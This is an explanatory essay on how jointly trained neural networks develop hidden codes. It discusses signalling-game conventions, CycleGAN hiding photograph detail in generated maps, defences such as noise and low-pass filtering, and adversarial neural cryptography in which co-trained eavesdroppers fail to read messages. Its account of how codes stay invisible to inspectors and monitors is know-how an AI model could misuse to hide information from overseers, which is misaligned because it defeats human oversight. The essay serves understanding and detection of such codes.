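# Joint training of sender and receiver as a cause of hidden codes

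## What a hidden code needs, and what joint training supplies

Joint training means adjusting two or more neural networks in one training run towards a shared objective. Often one network produces something a person can also inspect, such as a picture, a set of labels or a paragraph of English, and the other takes it as input. This output sometimes carries information that the person does not notice. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) reported an early case, in which an image translator's pictures contained a nearly imperceptible signal that let it recover the originals. Joint training seems the obvious cause, because networks that learn together can settle on a private code, while networks trained separately seem to have no way of doing so. How far this explanation holds depends on what a private code needs.

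When two flatmates share a shopping list, the one who writes it is the sender, the one who takes it to the shop is the receiver, and the list is the message. Its overt meaning is what it conveys to anyone who follows the ordinary conventions of its medium, in this case to buy milk, rice and soap. The writer might tend to put whatever has run out at the top, and the shopper might learn from experience to buy from the top when money is short. The shopper can then tell from the order which items are urgent, but a stranger who found the list could not. The order is a hidden code, a regularity in the message that carries information to the receiver beyond the overt meaning. The flatmates need not have planned it or kept it secret. Rewriting the list in alphabetical order would expose the code, because a stranger would still buy the same goods but the shopper would no longer know what is urgent.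 A rewriting test likewise changes the form of a message, keeps the overt meaning, and measures how much worse the receiver does.

Replacing the flatmates with neural networks requires three more terms. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss is a number that measures how bad the output is. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (the gradient), shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Many of the relevant systems use a reconstruction loss, which penalises the difference between the original input and what the receiver recovers from the message.

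### Reward, room and convention

For a hidden code to form, some part of the loss must fall when the receiver gets more information than the message's overt meaning carries. Reconstruction losses meet this condition almost by definition. The caption "a dog on a beach" leaves out the colour of the dog's collar, so a loss that measures how well the receiver reconstructs the whole photograph rewards any means of conveying that colour.

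A hidden code also needs room for the message to vary without changing its overt meaning or incurring a penalty that outweighs the reward. There is usually more room than people expect. For example, a list of ten items can be put in 3,628,800 different orders that all mean the same thing to an outside reader, so the choice of order can carry almost 22 bits.

A hidden code also needs a convention that both the sender and the receiver follow. Putting urgent items first on a shopping list doesn't help if the shopper thinks the first items are optional.

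Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, asked what learned codes of any kind need. They rebuilt models from game theory, artificial life, cognitive science and linguistics in one simplified framework. They found that learners must create and pass on information about which signal goes with which thing, that something must work against ambiguity, and that some information must be lost, for example through forgetting, so that a poor code does not stay in place forever. Gradient descent on a reconstruction loss plausibly meets all three requirements, since the loss penalizes ambiguous messages and each update partly overwrites what came before. Their list does not include spare room because the signals in their models served no other purpose, whereas a hidden code has to fit inside a message that already means something.

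### Why parts trained apart tend to disagree

Joint training bears most directly on the convention, for reasons David Lewis's 1969 analysis of conventions explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people can match their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it. Lewis applied the idea to signals through the story of Paul Revere. A sexton hangs no lantern in the belfry if the British troops are staying put, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Revere acts on what he sees. Two lanterns don't resemble the sea, and using one for sea and two for land would have worked just as well if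 both men had followed that scheme.

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes a simple version of the game. Nature picks one of three states. The sender observes the state and sends one of three signals. The receiver observes only the signal and picks one of three acts. Both earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. In a perfect code, each state has its own signal and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act. There are six ways to assign the three signals to the three states, so there are six perfect codes, all equally good. Suppose two teams each train a pair, and each pair learns one of the six codes at random. If the sender from one team is then paired with the receiver from the other, they will get one state in three right on average, which is no better than guessing.

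Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and help one another with hints about colour or rank. They trained twelve agents by self-play, in which one agent controls both seats, varying only the random seed and the details of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run took the same hint as a cue to play the second card. The hint still truthfully identified the cards of that colour, but the added instruction to discard or play was a hidden code that worked only within the pair that had trained together.

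In the same work, the team chose an existing self-play agent for a trial with human players, one that did well with partners it hadn't trained with. It scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so separate training runs can reach much the same conventions without any contact if the method and architecture push them the same way. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points with that agent, against 15.75 with an agent trained by the team's own method, which suggests that two networks understanding each other is weak evidence that people can understand either of them.

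The team's method, other-play, relabels the colours at random for each player during training, so that no convention can depend on which colour is which. Adding it to the original agents raised the score between agents that had not trained together from 2.52 to 15.32. It did not remove every private convention. One of the resulting agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are relabelled. Scrambling a message removes only the codes that depend on what was scrambled, so passing a rewriting test does not prove that a message has no hidden code.

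The choice of code is not always arbitrary, because some solutions stand out. Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not talk beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Networks rarely share that kind of background, but a given message may take the same energy for each of them to send. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, studied senders whose messages take different amounts of energy and whose topics come up with unequal frequency. The best code then uses low-energy messages for common topics and high-energy messages for rare ones, and independently trained agents can, in principle, all arrive at it. When two messages take the same energy, though, self-play breaks the tie arbitrarily, so independently trained agents may settle on different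 codes. For hidden codes, this suggests that separate training protects least when some distortions of the message carry a clearly lower penalty than others and some of the missing facts are clearly more useful.

### A nudge and a gain

A toy model, invented for illustration and not taken from any published work, puts numbers on all this. Let the overt meaning of a message leave out a single bit, which is either +1 or −1. The sender can slip the bit in by adding a small nudge of size e to the message, upwards for +1 and downwards for −1. The receiver multiplies whatever nudge it finds by a gain g and takes the product as its guess. The loss is

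(1 − ge)² + ce²

where the first term is the squared error in the guess and the second charges for visible distortion at a price c. With no nudge at all, the loss is 1.

Suppose first that the receiver is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the sender trains. For a given gain g, the sender's best nudge is g/(g² + c), and the remaining loss is c/(g² + c). Set c = 100. If the frozen gain is 1, the best nudge is 0.0099 and the loss is 0.990, hardly better than sending nothing. If the frozen gain is 100, the best nudge is again 0.0099, but the loss is only 0.0099, so almost all of the information gets through. An inspector who looked only at the messages would see the same small nudge in both cases and could not tell whether it worked as a code, because that also depends on the receiver.

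If the gain g is trained too, a smaller nudge is enough as g grows. With e = 1/g, the bit still arrives intact and the loss is c/g², which can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The distortion penalty was meant to keep the message clean, but under joint training it mainly makes the code fainter.

That cannot go on forever in practice, because real messages have limited precision. If random noise of typical size s disturbs the message, the receiver amplifies the noise along with the nudge, which adds g²s² to the loss. The code then reduces the loss only if cs² is less than 1, which is the requirement of spare room written as an inequality. At c = 100, with noise of size 0.001, the best gain is about 99.5 and the loss is about 0.02. With noise of 0.1 or more, it is best to send nothing.

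If training starts at g = e = 0, the slope of the loss is zero in both directions, because the sender gains nothing by nudging a message that the receiver will read without regard to nudges, and the receiver gains nothing by amplifying a nudge of zero. Skyrms calls the same stalemate in signalling games a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, and neither can do better by changing alone. In the noiseless toy model, the stalemate is easily broken because networks start from small random weights rather than exact zeros. Once g is slightly positive, the sender does better with a slightly positive e, which in turn makes a larger g worthwhile. A large c slows this growth but does not stop it.

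The random starting values also determine which code emerges. A pair with g = 100 and e = 0.0099 performs exactly as well as a pair with both signs reversed. But if the sender from one pair is matched with the receiver from the other, the loss is about 3.97, about four times the loss when the sender sends nothing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a similar case in which robots learn to swerve left or right, with the direction varying randomly between training runs, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

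### How the sender bends towards the receiver

The toy model hides one thing by being so small. A sender under joint training does two jobs at once, and Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, managed to separate them. In their version of Lewis's game a speaker describes an object and a listener has to reconstruct it. They proved that the loss splits exactly in two:

loss = H(X | M) + average divergence between the ideal listener and the actual one

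The first term is the uncertainty about the object X that remains once the message M is known, so it measures how ambiguous the code is. The second measures how far the listener's guesses are from those of the best possible listener for that speaker. Training the listener affects only the second term. Training the speaker affects both, so the speaker moves towards clear messages and also towards messages that the listener can already interpret well at that stage of training. The second pressure fades as the listener approaches the best possible one.

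Rita and colleagues compared a listener that trains continuously alongside the speaker with listeners that they reset and retrained from scratch after every speaker update. They traced the poor structure of many such codes to the speaker and listener overfitting to each other on the training data. When they controlled for this overfitting, the codes became more compositional (built from reusable parts) and generalised better to new objects. Resetting the listener therefore doesn't remove the code, since the pressure towards unambiguous messages remains, but it does require the code to be learnable by a new listener.

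To find out how much information the speaker's messages carried, they froze the speaker and trained a new listener on those messages from scratch. A network that does this is an eavesdropper. It is like a third flatmate who has compared fifty shopping lists with fifty receipts and may well know about the milk. An outside reader is a person or network that has never trained on the sender's messages and reads only their overt meaning, like the stranger who picks up the shopping list.

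### Grades of coupling

Joint training is the tightest way to link two networks. It covers any run that updates both towards a shared objective, whether or not gradients pass through the message. Gradients often cannot, because words are discrete, but rewarding the sender whenever the receiver succeeds is enough to shape a code. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) deals with agents that have no access to each other's weights or gradients, and notes that agents which learn to communicate often do so in ways that neither people nor separately trained agents can understand.

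In sequential training, the engineers train the sender first, fix it, and then train the receiver on its outputs. The toy sender has only the distortion penalty to reduce, so it settles at e = 0. Real senders seldom settle at exactly zero. If the toy sender left a stray nudge of 0.001, a receiver trained afterwards would learn a gain of 1,000 and read the bit perfectly. The receiver can therefore exploit a leak, but training it doesn't enlarge the leak because the sender is fixed.

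If the receiver is frozen, the sender can still adapt, but only to sensitivities the receiver already has. The case of g = 100 shows that these can be more than enough for a hidden code. Freezing the receiver therefore prevents such a code only if the receiver happens to be insensitive to small disturbances.

Independent training goes further. Each part learns from ground-truth data, and neither receives the other's outputs until both are trained. The toy receiver then gets no nudges during training, so it has nothing to learn a gain from. Any code that appears must come from something the two parts had in common beforehand.

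A sender and receiver may have a good deal in common, which is why shared weights or a shared starting point also count as a grade of coupling. Two toy pairs that begin from the same small positive g and e will end with the same signs, so either sender will work with either receiver. The human parallel is a note to oneself. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions in much the philosophers' sense, as arbitrary patterns that coordinate a past self with a future one. Someone who ties a knot in a handkerchief as a reminder doesn't have to negotiate its meaning with anyone, because the same person ties it and finds it.

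### Three claims in one

"Joint training causes hidden codes" can mean that joint training is necessary for them, that it is sufficient for them, or that it makes them more likely. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

One solid example of a hidden code passing between parts that had not trained together would show that joint training is not necessary. The frozen receiver with a gain of 100 shows what such an example would look like.

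Even the theory most favorable to joint training doesn't guarantee that every jointly trained pair will develop a code. Skyrms shows that when two states are equally likely and signals carry no penalty, evolving populations almost always find a perfect code, but that this stops being true when one state is much more common than the other or when there are three states. Some populations then get stuck with senders and receivers that partly or wholly ignore each other. Penalties for signaling and listening can make this problem worse. In one of his examples, the rarer state occurs a third of the time, the right act has a payoff of 1, sending one of the signals carries a penalty of 0.3, and listening carries a penalty of 0.1. A sender and receiver who ignore each other then tend to stay that way, because either one does strictly worse by changing alone. One could add the condition that reward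 and room must both be plentiful, but then joint training would not be producing the code by itself.

The claim that joint training makes hidden codes more likely is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to test. A test would have to keep the task, networks, reward and room for a code the same, change only how the sender's and receiver's training is coupled, and measure how much the receiver gets beyond the overt meaning. The Hanabi scores show that codes from self-play tend to be specific to the pair that developed them, but not how much hidden information the same agents would have exchanged if they had learned some other way.

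## Image translation that hides the photograph in the map

A network can easily be trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps if every photograph comes with the matching map. But many tasks have no such pairs. For example, nobody has a photograph of the scene in front of Monet's easel. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) proposed CycleGAN, a method that needs only two unmatched collections, such as a folder of photographs and a folder of maps.

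### A round trip with four networks

CycleGAN trains two generators, one that turns photographs into maps and one that turns maps into photographs. It also trains two discriminators, one for each kind of image. The map discriminator learns to distinguish real maps from generated ones, while the first generator learns to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as real. The other generator and discriminator do the same with photographs.

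Looking real isn't enough, because a generator could pass this test with a perfectly convincing map of the wrong neighbourhood. The discriminator never learns which photograph the map came from. The designers therefore added a cycle loss. Let S be the generator that turns photographs into maps and R the one that turns maps into photographs. For photographs x and maps y,

cycle loss = average of |R(S(x)) − x| + average of |S(R(y)) − y|

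where the bars stand for the pixel-by-pixel absolute difference between two images. A photograph goes to S, which draws a map. The map goes to R, which has to produce the original photograph again, and any difference counts against both generators. The full objective multiplies the cycle loss by 10 and adds it to the losses from the discriminators.

In the loop from photograph to map and back, S is the sender, the map is the message and R is the receiver. In the loop that starts from a map, the two networks swap roles. This is the tightest form of joint training because pixel values are continuous, so gradients pass straight through the message. Zhu and colleagues noted that their system amounts to two autoencoders, networks that convert an input into an intermediate form and then restore it. In their system, the intermediate form has to look like an image from the other collection.

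The cycle loss improves the translations. When people saw a real map next to a generated one, they took CycleGAN's map for the real one in 23% of trials, and no competing method got above 3%. A related task was to turn street photographs into colour-coded labels for road, car, tree and so on. Without the cycle loss, the system produced the same labels for every photograph.

An ordinary map, however, does not contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph accurately, as the loss requires. A map shows a building as a plain grey shape. The roof could be red or white, and the garden could have a tree in one corner or another, so many photographs fit the same map. A receiver that used only what the map openly shows could do no better than give each pixel the median colour of all the photographs that fit, which would produce a bland image with no details on the roof. Any means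 of conveying the missing details therefore lowers the loss.

The map also has plenty of room for hidden data. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If each number could carry one bit by either staying the same or rising by one brightness level, the map could hold about 25 kilobytes of extra data, enough for a decent JPEG of a photograph that size. In the original CycleGAN experiments, the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals even after passing through a map. The team reported this as an observation about reconstruction quality, but it was also a hint that the map held hidden data.

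### Dots on a white roof

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (passes through the training images), then gave it photographs it had not seen. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was solid grey there, yet the photograph reconstructed from the map had the dots in exactly the same places as the original. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

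They stretched the contrast within each small patch of the map to find the missing information. Areas that had looked blank were full of fine texture, unlike the same areas in a real map.

They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. The change was close to its maximum once the noise reached about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is too weak for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Both are rewriting tests, since the map still shows the same streets and buildings afterwards. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did much less damage. The receiver therefore relied mostly on tiny differences between adjacent pixels (the high frequencies) and much less on the broad shapes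 that a person would recognise as the map.

Another experiment examined how the code works. The team pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, generated a new map, and subtracted the original map from it to isolate the change that encoded the tree. They did this with the tree in two different positions. When they added both changes to the original map, the receiver produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws, so the parts of the code add up within one map. But when they added one of these changes to the map of a different place, the receiver did not always produce a tree and sometimes produced visual glitches, so the code had no fixed symbol for "tree" that an inspector could look up.

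### How much the receiver contributes

These experiments establish that the pair had a hidden code. Whether joint training was responsible for it is a separate question, and the evidence for that comes from an analogy with adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack makes a small, calculated change to a network's input that forces a particular output. Chu and colleagues carried one out on the trained receiver. They chose a target photograph x* and an arbitrary starting map, and used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels until the receiver produced the target. In symbols, they searched for the map y that minimises

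|R(y) − x*|

Adding a faint signal to virtually any map made it yield the chosen photograph, and the altered map looked the same as the original.

The cycle loss for photographs has nearly the same form, |R(S(x)) − x|. Instead of adjusting one map at a time, training adjusts a sender that produces such maps for every photograph. It also adjusts the receiver in the attacker's favour. Designers would usually want a network to resist such attacks, but the cycle loss rewards this one for being susceptible. The three researchers repeated the attack at different stages of training and found that the change needed to force a convincing photograph shrank as training went on. They interpreted this as the receiver cooperating by becoming more susceptible. The same happens in the toy model, where a growing gain lets the sender use a fainter nudge.

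This is weak evidence for a causal claim. The paper reports the trend without figures, so it is unclear how much the perturbation shrank or whether it shrank in more than one training run. More importantly, the paper reports no control in which the sender was paired with a separately trained receiver, so the receiver may have become more sensitive for reasons unrelated to the sender. To turn a map into a realistic photograph, the receiver has to generate leaves, cars and shadows in areas of nearly uniform colour, and a network trained on this job alone might also come to amplify faint variations.

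The closest the paper comes to a comparison is a contrast with earlier attacks on variational autoencoders (autoencoders that add noise to their intermediate form), which needed visible changes to the input. But the two halves of a variational autoencoder also train together, and the attackers altered ordinary pictures rather than messages from one half to the other, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of joint training.

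The missing control would not have been hard to run, because the map dataset contains matching pairs. One could train a map-to-photograph network on those pairs, record how large a perturbation the attack needs at each stage, then freeze the network and train a sender against it with the usual cycle loss and discriminators. If the reconstructions were as good as those from joint training and the signal was as faint, joint training would have added little. This is plausible, because attackers can also steer networks that have never trained with a sender. If the signal had to be visibly stronger, or the reconstructions were worse, the difference would measure what joint training contributes.

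An experiment in *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) shows more clearly that the receiver had learned something specific to its partner. One baseline was a CycleGAN trained on photographs of shoes and line drawings of their edges. Its generators also received random numbers, so that one drawing could lead to several different shoes. Given a real drawing and five sets of random numbers, the receiver produced five differently coloured shoes. Given a drawing its partner had made from a photograph, it produced the same shoe every time, closely matching the one in the photograph, even though a person couldn't tell the shoe's colour from the drawing. This is good evidence for a convention between the two, though a receiver trained later on the drawings of a fixed sender might have learned to do the same.

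Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, came closer to separating joint training from the reward for hiding something. They trained CycleGAN to translate between frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and colour-coded label maps of the same scenes. In the loop from frame to labels and back, adding slight noise to the labels made the reconstruction error rise sharply, as expected if the noise destroyed a hidden signal. In the loop from labels to frame and back, the error rose only in proportion to the noise. Both loops used the same two jointly trained networks, so the coupling was identical. They differed because the labels cannot show the texture of the road, while a frame can openly show everything the labels contain.

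Joint training therefore seems insufficient by itself to cause hidden codes, but the pattern has exceptions. Bashkirova and colleagues also translated videos of one animated actor into videos of another performing the same actions against the same background, so each image had exactly one counterpart, and they still found signs of hidden information. UNIT, a different cycle-consistent model, was highly sensitive to noise in both directions.

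Sometimes the sender hides information that it could have shown. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN in *Focus on Content not Noise* to turn drawings of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images. In one case the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the receiver used it to reconstruct the original drawing of many nuclei almost perfectly. The sender could have shown them all, but training did little to encourage this, because an image with fewer nuclei looks just as real to a discriminator.

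*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the 2017 result similarly, as a way to satisfy the cycle loss without learning the intended translation. This explanation fits the missing nuclei. It also fits a street scene in which Bashkirova and colleagues found that a car labelled partly as building and partly as tree was still reconstructed as a perfect car. It fits the white roof less well, because a correct map would not include the dots.

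### Taking away the room or the reward

Most of the proposed remedies still train the sender and receiver together, but make the hidden signal either harder to transmit or unnecessary. If they work, that is further evidence that joint training needs favourable conditions to produce a code.

The simplest defence adds random noise to the generated image before the receiver sees it, so a receiver that amplifies faint signals amplifies the noise as well. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN this way on aerial photographs and maps, with noise of roughly 8 brightness levels out of 256. To measure the remaining code, they replaced every colour in a generated map with the closest colour from the palette of real maps, which removes faint variations but keeps the streets and buildings. This raised the reconstruction error by 21.8 points for ordinary CycleGAN and by 12.3 for the version trained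 with noise. On video game frames, the increases were 27.4 and 9.2.

Their other remedy was an additional discriminator that receives the original and the reconstruction together and classifies which is which. Comparison with the original makes it easier to detect a reconstruction that is suspiciously good in some respects and slightly off in others. This reduced the increase in error to 7.5 on maps and 11.4 on game frames, although the system still hid some details, such as road markings.

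The improvement on the game frames may come partly from a weaker reward for exact reconstruction, because the team also cut the weight of the cycle loss from 10 to 5 in one direction and to 3 in the other when training with noise. On maps, where the version with noise kept the original weights, a separate measure of sensitivity to noise fell only from 251 to 222. A small increase in error also doesn't guarantee that a translation contains no hidden information. UNIT scored 6.4 on the game frames, better than either remedy, but its labels were so poor that the reconstruction had little detail for the palette test to degrade.

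A low-pass filter removes fine detail directly. Utz and colleagues converted each generated image into a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does, and set the 50% with the highest frequencies to zero. They filtered only the copy that went to the receiver for the cycle loss, so the discriminator still received the unfiltered image. They compared this filter with added noise and with a frozen denoiser, a network trained beforehand to remove random noise from images.

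For their test, they trained another network to find nuclei in real microscope images, using the generated images as training data and the receiver's reconstructed drawings as labels. If the labels include nuclei that only the hidden code conveyed, the network learns to mark nuclei that aren't there. The table shows results on the more varied of their two datasets, averaged over three runs. Precision is the percentage of marked nuclei that were real, and F1 combines it with the percentage of real nuclei found. To count as a match, a marked nucleus had to overlap the true one by at least 50%, or 75% under the stricter standard.

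| Training method | Precision (50%) | F1 (50%) | F1 (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 74.3 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 94.0 | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Frozen denoiser | 92.3 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Added noise | 87.0 | 50.3 | 44.5 |

At the looser standard, the filter raised precision a lot but had little effect on the share of real nuclei found, as one would expect if it mainly removed phantom labels. At the stricter standard, the share of real nuclei found also rose, from 40.2% to 55.6%, so the network seems to have learned more accurate outlines as well. The frozen denoiser did about as well as the filter at the looser standard, but some reconstructed drawings still contained nuclei that the images did not show. Added noise seems to have removed the code but made training unstable, with F1 varying by around 37 points between runs. The second dataset's images all came from one experiment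 and contained less hidden information from the start. There, the filter raised F1 at the looser standard only from 92.1 to 94.1, a gain smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary CycleGAN.

This kind of filter works because the code happens to be in the high frequencies. It would not stop a pair of networks from using faint, gradual changes of shade across the whole image, though these can carry much less information and may be easier for a discriminator to detect.

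The remaining approach is to give the missing information a separate channel. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where the system could store whatever the map can't show, but they did not test it. Almahairi and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which each translation produces an image and a short list of numbers describing what the image leaves out, and the receiver gets both. When they added noise to the generated drawings, the reconstructed shoes degraded less than in the baseline, which suggests that much of the information had moved into the numbers. The receiver also produced varied shoes again when given the sender's drawing with different numbers.

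*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds such a channel for cases where the target images contain something the source images lack, such as printed place names on maps. When an ordinary CycleGAN translates a map into a photograph and back, it has to recover the names from a photograph that wouldn't normally show them, so it hides them there. StegoGAN uses a small network to pick out the features with no counterpart in a photograph, keep them out of the generated photograph and pass them directly to the receiver. Adding light noise to the photograph discourages hiding the names in it.

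With French aerial photographs and maps, the share of map pixels that closely matched the true colour rose from 15.1% with CycleGAN to 66.1%. In the brain scan test, the source images were all healthy, but 60% of the target images showed tumours. Pixels wrongly drawn as tumour fell from 21.9 to 1.1 in ten thousand. These figures measure invented place names and tumours, so they show better translations but give only indirect evidence about the hidden code.

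One could also drop the loop from the richer images to the poorer ones and back, as do two systems that Wu and colleagues cite. This removes the reward for hiding information but may make the translation worse. In the original CycleGAN experiments, training with only one of the two loops was often unstable, and the outputs collapsed into near-copies of each other, especially in the direction whose loop had been removed.

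### One network in both roles

Researchers still use the cycle loss in new designs. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCycleFlow*, replaced the two generators with a single network that learns how to change an image step by step. Running the changes forwards turns a photograph into a map, and running them backwards turns a map into a photograph. In its fastest mode it does this in one step. If v(x) is the change the network calculates for a photograph x, and w(m) is the change the same network calculates when it starts from a map m, then

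m = x + v(x), and the reconstruction is m − w(m)

The reconstruction is perfect only if w(m) equals v(x), so the network has to recover from the map alone exactly what it removed from the photograph, including any dots on the roof. The new design therefore keeps the old incentive to hide information, and it ties sender and receiver together even more closely because they share all their weights. The cycle loss has a weight of 1 instead of CycleGAN's 10, which might weaken that incentive.

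Zhou and colleagues mention that cycle-consistent models may hide unmatched information. Their system achieved an average FID of 55.1 across ten translation tasks, including aerial photographs to maps and back, compared with 62.6 for the best earlier method. FID measures how closely the overall statistics of generated images match those of real ones, and lower is better. It does not measure whether the receiver depends on details that people can't see, so a system could score well and still use a hidden code.

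## Neural networks that learn to encrypt

*Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016) made secrecy the goal of training. It trained a sender and a receiver together, and trained a third network to read the messages between them. In CycleGAN, by contrast, the hidden signal was a by-product of a loss designed for something else, and no outside network was trained to read it.

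### Two partners, a key and an opponent

The names come from cryptography, where Alice traditionally sends a secret message to Bob while Eve listens in. Here all three are neural networks. In the main experiment, Alice takes a message of 16 random bits (the plaintext, P) and a key of 16 random bits (K), and produces 16 numbers between −1 and 1 (the ciphertext, C). Bob receives C and K and has to recover P, while Eve receives only C. Each message has a new key.

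This task has a perfect solution, the one-time pad. Alice flips a plaintext bit if the matching key bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the key bit is 0, an operation called XOR. Bob undoes the flips by applying the same key. If the key is random, secret and never reused, the ciphertext contains no information about the plaintext. Alice can match key bits to plaintext bits in any order, as long as Bob uses the same order. With 16 bits there are about 21 trillion equally good orders, and Abadi and Andersen note that their networks were equally likely to arrive at any of them. Alice and Bob have to arrive at the same order through joint training. If they were instead trained separately to imitate a known cipher, the engineers would choose the order.

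Let d be the distance between two strings of bits, in effect the number of bits that differ. Then

Eve's loss: L_E = d(P, Eve(C))

Bob's error: L_B = d(P, Bob(C, K))

It might seem that Alice and Bob should minimise L_B − L_E, which rewards them for every bit that Eve gets wrong. But if they succeeded completely, Eve would get all 16 bits wrong, and could then get all 16 right by flipping its answers. An Eve that is always wrong has all the information in the message. Eve has learned nothing only if its guesses are no better than coin tosses, which means 8 wrong bits on average. Alice and Bob therefore minimise

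L_B + (8 − L_E)² / 8²

The second term is 0 when Eve gets 8 bits wrong and 1 when it gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Squaring keeps the penalty small near chance. An Eve with 7 wrong bits adds only 0.016 to the loss, so Alice and Bob gain little by removing its last small advantage. Abadi and Andersen accepted this because penalties proportional to Eve's success had not worked well.

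Training alternates between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve. In one successful run, Bob's error fell first, and Eve's then fell more gradually. Around step 10,000, a change in Alice and Bob's code undid Eve's progress. By about step 15,000, Bob decoded messages almost perfectly while Eve was close to chance.

### A fresh Eve reads more

Six of the twenty runs with 16-bit messages failed, either because Bob's average error never fell below 0.05 bits or because Eve's never rose above 7.3. In the other fourteen, Eve seemed unable to read the messages. Abadi and Andersen then stopped training Alice and Bob and retrained Eve from scratch five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. The new Eves' errors averaged 6.1 bits and ranged from 4.67 to 6.97, all below the 7.3 bits that the original Eve's error had to exceed for a run to count as a success.

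The difference is larger than it looks. If Eve gets a fraction p of the bits wrong, a standard result in information theory implies that its guesses contain at least

16 × (1 − H(p)) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An error of 7.3 bits gives a minimum of about 0.09 bits. An error of 6.1 gives about 0.7, more than seven times as much, and an error of 4.67 gives about 2.1.

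The gap has several plausible causes. Alice and Bob kept changing their cipher during training specifically to defeat the original Eve, while the new Eves had a fixed target and plenty of time. Recording the best of several attempts may also account for some of the gap. In any case, an eavesdropper that trains alongside the pair is a poor test of what their messages reveal, because the pair has trained to exploit its weaknesses.

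Abadi and Andersen counted a run as a success if Bob's error was at most 0.05 bits and the retrained Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong, a criterion they called somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs passed. Messages of 32 and 64 bits gave broadly similar results.

Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A fourth network turned Bob's secret key into a public key, which all the others received. In most runs Alice and Bob appeared to communicate secretly until a retrained Eve decrypted the messages nearly as well as Bob. Since Eve never had the secret key, Bob's earlier advantage must have come mainly from learning the code with Alice. The failures are therefore more relevant to hidden codes than the successes, because Eve had been kept out by a convention that any eavesdropper could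 learn from enough examples. In one run the messages withstood five retrained Eves. Abadi and Andersen thought this was probably security by obscurity, and when they trained Alice and Bob further, Eve could decrypt those messages too.

In another experiment, Alice was trained to publish a useful number without revealing a related one. Abadi and Andersen generated sets of four correlated values, A, B, C and D. Alice received the first three and produced a public estimate of D, along with a ciphertext that let Bob estimate D more accurately. Eve tried to work out C from the estimate and the ciphertext. Early in training, Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a network that knew only how C is distributed, but this advantage later fell to zero. The result offers limited reassurance, because this Eve trained alongside Alice and Bob.

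These results are limited evidence about codes that arise unintentionally. Alice and Bob's loss explicitly rewarded secrecy, and the main experiment gave them a shared key that Eve lacked. The ciphertext also had no overt meaning to preserve, so the networks didn't have to fit their code into an ordinary message.

### Taking the ciphers apart

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016), in *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt*, wrote that the algorithm "isn't any good" and cited Schneier's Law: "Anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break." An Eve that trains alongside Alice and Bob is part of the design process, so its failure to break the cipher is to be expected under this rule. Zhang, James and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Encryption Schemes Based on the Neural Networks*, noted that the scheme's security was unknown and examined its statistical behaviour and its response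 to stronger adversaries. Xiong, Cai and colleagues, in *Towards Neural Network-based Communication System*, addressed a different weakness, the lack of protection against someone who alters messages in transit.

The original networks were hard to analyse because they mixed the bits in complicated ways. Changing one key bit typically caused large changes in three to six of the 16 ciphertext numbers. In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) therefore built a network simple enough to analyse. It turns each bit into an angle, 0 or 180 degrees, and adds the angles. Adding two angles of 180 degrees brings you back to 0, just as flipping a bit twice restores it. With whole-number weights, the network thus performs XOR, and its cipher can be written as a short formula. The same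 network served as both Alice and Bob.

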